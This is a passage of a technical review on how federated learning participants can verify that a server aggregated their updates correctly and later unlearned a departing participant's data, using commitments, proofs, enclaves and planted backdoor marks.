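Using two servers can make checking even faster. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) reports verifying 20,000 parameters in 9.5 milliseconds, but the scheme fails if the two servers collude.

EIFL needs honest participants. A participant that shares a wrong number can make a correct sum fail the check, and one that helps the server can make a false sum pass. Liao and colleagues assume that neither happens, and cite earlier work which showed that nobody can verify the sum if participants help the server cheat.

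### Checking a server that filters

A server that uses robust aggregation is supposed to leave some updates out, and checking the sum doesn't tell participants whether it applied its exclusion rule correctly. In *PVBRF-ID* (2026), participants post commitments to their updates on a public board, and two servers publish a list of the updates they accepted. Anyone can confirm that the total matches the list, but not that the servers had good reason to reject the other updates. The protocol in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) also verifies how the server measured the similarity of updates and which ones it excluded.

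*Kick Bad Guys Out!* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes CustodianFL, which filters the models that participants return. The server first compares each returned model with earlier ones. If any looks suspicious, it measures how far each model is from the previous global model and discards those that are unusually far away. It then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show participants that it ran these steps correctly, without revealing their models to each other.

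The proof is 128 bytes, and participants can check it in 3 milliseconds. Producing it took the server 33 seconds for a small image classifier and 100 seconds for the larger ResNet-56. These times cover a single layer, which in the small classifier holds 7,936 of about 1.2 million parameters. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a proof for the whole classifier would take about 83 minutes.

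The filter can also be unfair even when the proof is valid. In most of the experiments, the server discarded any model whose distance exceeded the average by more than half a standard deviation. If a false alarm triggered this filter in a round with only honest participants, it would discard about 31 percent of their models, assuming the distances follow a bell curve. The proof must also refer to the updates that participants sent, for instance through commitments. Otherwise, a server could run the filter correctly on made-up updates.

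PRoVeFL divides the work among several servers and assumes at least one is honest. Each participant encrypts its update, gives each server one part of it, and publishes a commitment to every parameter. The servers compute the comparisons the filter needs, such as the distance between two updates, and check each other's results against the commitments. Decryption requires all the servers, so a single honest one can block it by refusing to take part.

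The check works with several robust aggregation rules, including Krum and the trimmed mean, but the amount of communication they require varies widely. With 200 participants and 100,000 parameters, Krum, which compares every pair of updates, required 26 gigabytes. A rule that compares each update with one trusted reference required 0.5 gigabytes.

The commitments may also reveal the parameters, because they contain no randomness. If participants rounded each parameter to 16 bits, anyone could recover it by trying all 65,536 possible values. *PVBRF-ID* prevents this by using commitments that include randomness.

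### Trusted hardware

A server can also run the aggregation inside an enclave, an isolated part of a processor that even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The enclave produces a signed report with a hash of the program it ran. Participants check that the hash matches the program they agreed to and that the signature traces back to the hardware's manufacturer. The program can include a filter without the long proving times of CustodianFL, but everyone has to trust the manufacturer.

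An enclave loses its memory when it restarts, so it depends on records that the server stores. A dishonest server could give it an old record and repeat a round with different participants. If the system adds random noise to protect privacy, the server could compare the two results to work out the noise and then the updates it hid.

Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, prevent this by asking a random group of participants to check the record in every round. The server can't ensure that its accomplices are chosen, and the chance that a forged record passes can be as low as one in 100 million. Qin and colleagues also use random audits, but with only one tester per round, so a single omission usually goes undetected.

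| Method | What a successful check shows | Who can check | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-lived trigger mark | The tester's update influenced the model | The tester | 1.03 seconds per round on ResNet-18 |
| VerifyNet and LightVeriFL | The result is the sum of the updates | Every participant | 1,934 seconds per round for LightVeriFL on ResNet-18 |
| EIFL | The result is the sum of the updates | Every participant | 0.17 seconds per round with 100,000 parameters |
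| CustodianFL | The server ran its filter correctly on one layer | Every participant | 33 to 100 seconds to prove, 3 milliseconds to check |
| PRoVeFL | The servers computed the filter's comparisons correctly | The other servers | 0.5 to 26 gigabytes, depending on the rule |
| Trusted hardware | The agreed program produced the result | Anyone who trusts the manufacturer | A small, constant amount of work per participant |

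Even a perfect proof covers only the updates that the server reports receiving. An enclave can't add an update that the server never passes on, and EIFL confirms the sum only over participants that the server lists as having stayed until the end. A hospital that the server falsely reports as absent will notice, but it needs evidence that it sent an update. A public board provides that evidence because everyone can see that the hospital's commitment arrived.

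## How a departing participant uses marks to check that its data were unlearned

A participant that leaves federated training may want the server to remove everything the global model learned from its data. Researchers call this federated unlearning. Privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation give people a right to have their personal data deleted, and a trained model can retain traces of data after all other copies are gone. The surest method is to retrain the model from the beginning without that participant, but this is slow and needs the other participants' help, so most research looks for faster methods that produce a similar model.

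The departing participant can't watch the server do any of this. It learns little by testing the new model on its own data, because a model may read one hospital's X-rays well after training only on other hospitals' X-rays. A mark helps because the model wouldn't learn it from anyone else's data.

### A mark that should disappear

The participant plants a mark before it leaves, confirms that the global model carries it, asks for deletion, and then tests the model again. If the mark is gone, the participant takes this as evidence that its data were unlearned.

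That inference assumes the mark would still be there if the server had kept the data. The assumption fails if ordinary training gradually erases the mark, or if the server removes the mark but keeps everything else the model learned from the participant.

### Scoring a method or checking a server

Many papers that "verify" unlearning with backdoors test an unlearning method, not whether a server carried it out. The researchers plant a backdoor in one participant's data, run their own unlearning method, and measure how much of the backdoor survives. Halimi and colleagues did this in 2022 for a method that trains the departing participant's model towards higher error on its own data. In *SIFU* (2022), the researchers set ten pixels in participants' images to their maximum value, then compared several unlearning methods over three successive requests to remove ten participants each. They knew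 that each method had run, so any mark that remained was a fault in the method. A dishonest server may instead skip the method and do just enough to pass the check.

Han, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Vertical Federated Unlearning via Backdoor Certification*, score a method for vertically split data, where the parties hold different facts about the same people. A bank and a shop with the same customers are an example. The researchers imitate this by giving one party the left half of every image and the other party the right half. The departing participant stamps a three-by-three-pixel pattern on up to 80 percent of its right halves and labels those images "8". To unlearn, it looks for parameters $W$ that maximise the error $L$ on its right halves $x^B$ with labels $y$, while staying close to a reference model:

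$$\max_{\|W - W_{\text{con}}\|_2 \le R} L(W;\, x^B, y)$$

The reference model $W_{\text{con}}$ is the global model with part of the departing participant's contribution subtracted. Without the limit $R$, the model could keep getting worse until it was useless. The other participants then train for a few more rounds without the marked data. The table shows the results with five participants, in percent.

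| Model | Accuracy, digits | Trigger success, digits | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Trigger success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 96.0 | 98.1 | 64.3 | 88.2 |
| Retrained without the marked data | 95.9 | 9.0 | 64.2 | 13.1 |
| After unlearning | 79.8 | 0.0 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| After unlearning and further training | 92.1 | 8.0 | 57.6 | 10.2 |

A model that never saw the trigger pattern still answers "8" about 9 percent of the time by accident, so a model with a trigger success rate of zero has learned to avoid that answer. The departing participant should therefore compare the rate with that of an unmarked model and treat a much lower rate, as well as a much higher one, as a warning.

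More worryingly, trigger success rose during the further training, slowly at first and then sharply, even though this training used none of the marked data. Han and colleagues therefore stop this training after about ten rounds on the digits and one to three on the other datasets. Since the backdoor returned without its data, it had probably been suppressed rather than removed, and a participant that tested at the recommended moment would not have noticed. The survey *Federated Unlearning in Edge Networks* (2026) lists this work among methods that replace "trust with proof", but the experiments include no dishonest server.

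### VeriFi and the right to verify

Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *VERIFI*, propose that a departing participant should have a "right to verify" as well as a right to be forgotten. Their procedure works as follows:

1. Early in training, participants can leave freely, because later rounds tend to overwrite what the model learned from them.
2. Once the model has settled, a participant that wants to leave notifies the server. It then plants a mark in its local model and uploads the result.
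3. The participant reports that it has finished marking, and the server runs an unlearning method.
4. For several rounds, the participant measures the mark in each new global model. If $\psi$ measures how strongly the mark shows, $w_{t_m}$ is the model at the time of marking and $w_{t+1}$ is the new one, the check passes when

$$\psi(w_{t_m}) - \psi(w_{t+1}) \ge \delta$$

5. The participant leaves, either satisfied or having told the others that it distrusts the result.

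A longer checking period gives more certainty, but it also lets the participant keep receiving improved models after it has stopped contributing to them. The federation has to agree on the length of the period in advance.

Gao and colleagues tried seven unlearning methods. The table gives the time each took on CIFAR-10 and how it changed the final model's accuracy.

| Method | What the server does | Seconds | Change in accuracy (points) |
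|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | Starts again without the participant | 8,158 | −4.17 |
| Retraining from a breakpoint | Starts again from a saved intermediate model | 930 | +0.18 |
| Calibrated subtraction | Subtracts an estimate of the participant's past updates, using the others' updates | 1,516 | −0.82 |
| Generated subtraction | Subtracts updates that a trained generator produces | 186 | −0.80 |
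| Individual subtraction | Subtracts the participant's own stored updates | 38 | +0.13 |
| Noise | Blurs the participant's latest update with random noise | 17 | −6.26 |
| Scale-to-unlearn | Shrinks the participant's latest update and pulls the model towards an earlier one | 22 | +0.05 |

They combined these with five kinds of mark. Three were familiar: a 64-bit parameter mark, a trigger patch, and adversarial examples to which the model gives two labels with nearly equal confidence. The other two use examples that the participant already has. In "forgettable memory", the participant picks the examples on which the model's error varies most from round to round, and trains on them until the error is steady. After unlearning, the error should vary again.

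In "erroneous memory", the participant takes the 10% of its examples with the highest error and keeps only those in the most common class. These might be handwritten sevens that the model often misclassifies as twos. The participant labels them all "2" and trains on them, so the model's error on these labels falls, and it should rise after unlearning.

### What the VeriFi experiments found

The tests covered photographs, faces, speech, skin lesions and chest X-rays, with 100 participants, ten of whom trained in each round. When a participant left and the server did nothing, the final CIFAR-10 model scored 85 percent on that participant's data, compared with 87 percent if the participant had stayed. Gao and colleagues conclude that the model still remembers the data, but a model that had forgotten it might score nearly as well because the other participants' photographs were similar. Without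 marks, none of the four measures they tried could detect every unlearning method, although full retraining and noise were fairly easy to detect.

Erroneous memory was the best mark. On every dataset it distinguished both kinds of retraining, noise, and scale-to-unlearn from the three subtraction methods, which had much weaker effects. It also withstood robust aggregation. Under Krum, the trigger patch worked only 6.2 percent of the time before unlearning, which left almost nothing to erase, but the error on the erroneous-memory examples still rose from 14.6 to 25.7 after retraining.

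The adversarial examples could detect only full retraining and noise, because the other methods barely moved the boundaries between classes. A2E, a scheme published in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*, also builds its marks from adversarial examples. Anyone using such marks should first measure how the federation's own unlearning method affects them.

Gao and colleagues argue against trigger patches because a patch affects everyone who uses the model. If a hospital teaches the global model that a white square means "healthy", the square also works on every other hospital's scans, and it may keep working after the hospital leaves. The marks they prefer use no artificial pattern but also have drawbacks. Erroneous memory lowered final accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.8 points, compared with 0.5 for the trigger patch. It also deliberately teaches the model wrong answers to difficult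 cases, which seems unwise in a model for diagnosing cancer.

### A mark planted at the end

In VeriFi, a participant announces its departure before it adds its mark. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, marking began in round 110 and unlearning in round 120, although the participant could have been contributing since the first round. A server that restored its model from round 109 would erase the mark completely but keep everything the model had learned from the participant until then.

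Scale-to-unlearn comes close to doing this. It replaces the other participants' updates with the difference between a saved model $w_{\text{saved}}$ and the current one $w$. If $\Delta_a$ is the departing participant's update, then with ten participants and the published settings the new model is

$$w + \frac{1}{10}\big[0.1\,\Delta_a + 9\,(w_{\text{saved}} - w)\big] = w + 0.01\,\Delta_a + 0.9\,(w_{\text{saved}} - w)$$

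This takes the model nine tenths of the way back to the saved one, which on CIFAR-10 came from round 40. The saved model had never contained the mark, but it could have learned from the participant for 40 rounds. The method's good scores therefore show that it removes recent marks, but give little evidence of whether it removes older influence.

Gao and colleagues report that most of their marks and the participant's real data respond to unlearning in similar ways. They demonstrate this with full retraining, which removes both. A departing participant needs the same comparison for a method that might remove one and leave the other.

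### The two error rates

Sommer and colleagues framed such a check as a hypothesis test in earlier work on ordinary machine learning, which makes it possible to calculate how often the result will be wrong. Suppose a participant has 20 secret triggers. Each works with probability 0.8 if the server kept the data and 0.1 if the server removed them. The participant concludes that the server kept the data if at least 9 triggers work. If $X$ is the number that work and the triggers behave independently, the error rates are

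$$P(X \le 8 \mid 0.8) \approx 0.0001 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(X \ge 9 \mid 0.1) \approx 0.00006$$

The participant would fail to detect about 0.01 percent of servers that kept the data and would wrongly accuse about 0.006 percent of honest ones.

Now suppose the server deletes nothing, but ordinary training has weakened the mark until each trigger works only 30 percent of the time. The chance that 8 or fewer work is then about 89 percent, so the participant would very likely conclude, wrongly, that its data had been unlearned.

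Such fading occurred in the VeriFi experiments. Without unlearning, the trigger patch still worked at the end of training in 58.2 percent of tests on handwritten digits, 54.6 percent on speech and 30.4 percent on CIFAR-10. At those rates, the test with 20 triggers would wrongly report deletion about 8, 14 and 88 percent of the time, respectively. On the digits and CIFAR-10, the three subtraction methods left the rates within about two points of these figures, so the test results would hardly differ from those without unlearning.

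More triggers help if the mark has only partly faded, but no number of them will help if its success rate has fallen to 10 percent. With 100 triggers and a threshold of 19, the test distinguishes a 30 percent success rate from a 10 percent one with an error rate of about 0.5 percent in each direction. Choosing that threshold requires knowing how quickly the mark fades. The participant could find out by planting a practice mark some weeks before leaving, then no longer refreshing it and recording its success rate after each round.

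Another solution is a mark that appears when the server deletes the data. The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) describes a design in which one set of examples plants a backdoor and another set keeps it inactive. When the server removes the second set, the backdoor starts to work. Fading is much less likely to be mistaken for deletion here, because it would have to produce a specific new behaviour. But the first set has to stay in the training data, so the design does not suit a participant that wants to withdraw everything. A successful deletion also leaves the model with a working backdoor.

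### How a dishonest server could pass

A server can look for the mark and remove only that, leaving the rest of what the model learned from the participant's data. *Evaluating of Machine Unlearning* (2024) notes that most existing checks cover only a small set of examples chosen in advance, so a server could make the model forget those and keep the rest. A participant can make this harder by marking many of its examples from the first round and telling nobody until it asks for deletion. It then has to keep the mark in the model throughout training, and a server that searches for backdoors, as in Sanitizer, may still find it.

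The server can also send the participant a different model from the one it uses. A server that marks models to trace leaks already gives every participant its own copy, so sending one of them a cleaned copy would take little extra work. If everyone is supposed to receive the same model, participants could expose a special copy by comparing hashes. If the server runs a public service, the participant could also test the model behind it. Neither check covers a model that the server uses privately.

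Finally, the server can keep an old model and return to it later. Gao and colleagues tested a similar case, in which a remaining participant saves a global model and uploads it after the unlearning. The departing participant, which was still checking, noticed the mark return when the saved model contained it, but the check still passed when the saved model was older than the mark. Gao and colleagues suggest looking for unusually large changes between successive models, which might expose a sudden return to an old version, but only while the participant is still receiving models.

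*A Continuous Verification Mechanism for Clients in Federated Unlearning* focuses on the problem that participants who have left can no longer check whether their data stay forgotten as training continues. A single check when they leave may be too early, since the backdoor in the vertical experiments later returned.

If the mark remains, the server may still have tried to unlearn the data. *Retaliatory Attacks Against Federated Unlearning via Data Leakage* (Sheng, Bao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a remaining participant reconstructs the deleted data and uses them to stop the global model from forgetting. In a second attack, the remaining participant makes the model perform badly specifically on the deleted data. A departing participant that measures only the model's error on its own data could mistake this damage for especially thorough unlearning.

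### Checks that need no earlier mark

A participant can't mark data it has already contributed. *TruVRF* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection to backdoor checks, along with their security risk, and proposes a check that requires no planted marks. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (Nguyen, Tuler de Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) recommends that federations plan for verification from the beginning, which would at least let participants mark their data before contributing it.

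In *EVE* (2026), when the user requests deletion, it slightly alters the data it asks the server to unlearn, so that unlearning them will also change the model's predictions for some chosen examples. The user designs the alteration so that the direction in which unlearning will push the parameters matches the direction that would move the chosen examples across a class boundary. If the predictions change as planned, the user concludes that the server ran the unlearning.

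This avoids both early marking and months of fading. However, the signal comes from the unlearning step, so the check suits approximate methods that use the submitted data to adjust the model. A server that honestly retrained from scratch would never use the altered data and might fail the check, even though retraining is the most thorough way to unlearn. In a federation, the participant would also have to keep its data private, for instance by computing the unlearning update itself.

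*PrivEraserVerify* (Goswami, 2026) combines saved checkpoints, differential privacy and a fingerprint check by the participants. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise that makes the resulting model hard to distinguish from one that never had the data. The method was up to two to three times as fast as retraining. The privacy guarantee applies only if the server adds the noise, so participants still need the fingerprint check to detect a server that skips this step.

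### Proving the unlearning computation

Instead of inspecting the finished model, a participant can ask the server to prove what it did. In a proof of retraining, the server records the parameters $w_t$, the data $d_t$ and the updating rule $g_t$ for every step. A verifier repeats the steps and requires

$$\|w_t - g_t(w_{t-1}, d_t)\| \le \varepsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_t \cap D_u = \emptyset$$

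where $D_u$ is the deleted data. The first condition says that each step gives the recorded result, within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ for rounding. The second says that no step used the deleted data. Trusted hardware or cryptographic proofs can reduce the tolerance to zero.

*Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that even this can fail. A provider that holds all the data can follow both conditions exactly and still steer the retraining so that the permitted data partly substitute for the deleted data. Its proof is valid because every recorded step happened. In tests on CIFAR-10, this dishonest retraining passed a backdoor check with probability 0.997, and honest retraining passed with probability 0.998.

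The experiments are less alarming than the paper's title. Before unlearning, the CIFAR-10 model had a perfect score on the data it was supposed to forget. Honest retraining lowered the score to 83.6 out of 100, and the two dishonest versions scored 82.4 and 83.8, so by this measure they retained almost nothing. A faster method, which forged the proof from old training records, kept the perfect score. It could satisfy a verifier who allowed small numerical errors, but the backdoor check caught it almost every time. Using marks and proofs together therefore works better than using either alone. The provider in these tests also chose every training example, which a federated server can't do, although it may be able to choose which participants train.

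Participants can check that the server applied an agreed unlearning formula by using the same kind of hash that verifies sums. In *Client-Verifiable and Efficient Federated Unlearning in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026), devices commit to hashes of their updates. The server combines the current updates with the departing devices' past contributions, all under encryption. The devices then decrypt the result and check it against the combined hashes. As a simplified example, suppose two remaining devices have updates of 3 and 4, and the formula subtracts a past contribution of 2, so the result should be 5. With powers of 2 as the hashes again, the devices compute 8 × 16 / 4 = 32, which is $2^5$. If the server skipped the subtraction, it would return 7, and the check would fail because $2^7$ is 128.

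This shows that the server followed the formula, which a mark can't show. But the formula may unlearn badly, as the subtraction methods did in VeriFi. Starfish, which the survey of edge networks describes, addresses this with a mathematical limit on how far the unlearned model can be from a retrained one. It divides the computation between two servers and assumes that they don't collude.

| Question | VeriFi | Vertical backdoor check | EVE | Hash check |
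|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who plants the mark? | The departing participant, after announcing that it will leave | The departing participant, in its training data | The user, in the data it asks the server to unlearn | Nobody |
| Who holds the key? | The departing participant | The researchers | The user | Each device can open its own commitment |
| Who runs the check? | The departing participant | The researchers | The user | The devices |
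| What access does the check need? | Parameters for the bit string, the model's outputs for the other marks | Queries | Queries before and after unlearning | The decrypted result and the hashes |
| Who must be honest? | The server and the remaining participants | Everyone | The server, about which model it uses | The devices, about their hashes |

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Verifiably Forgotten?* that requiring participants to give auditors proof of federated unlearning can expose the deleted data, because the difference between gradients can be enough to reconstruct it. A hospital that asks for deletion to protect its patients should therefore find out what the proof contains and who will see it before agreeing to provide it.
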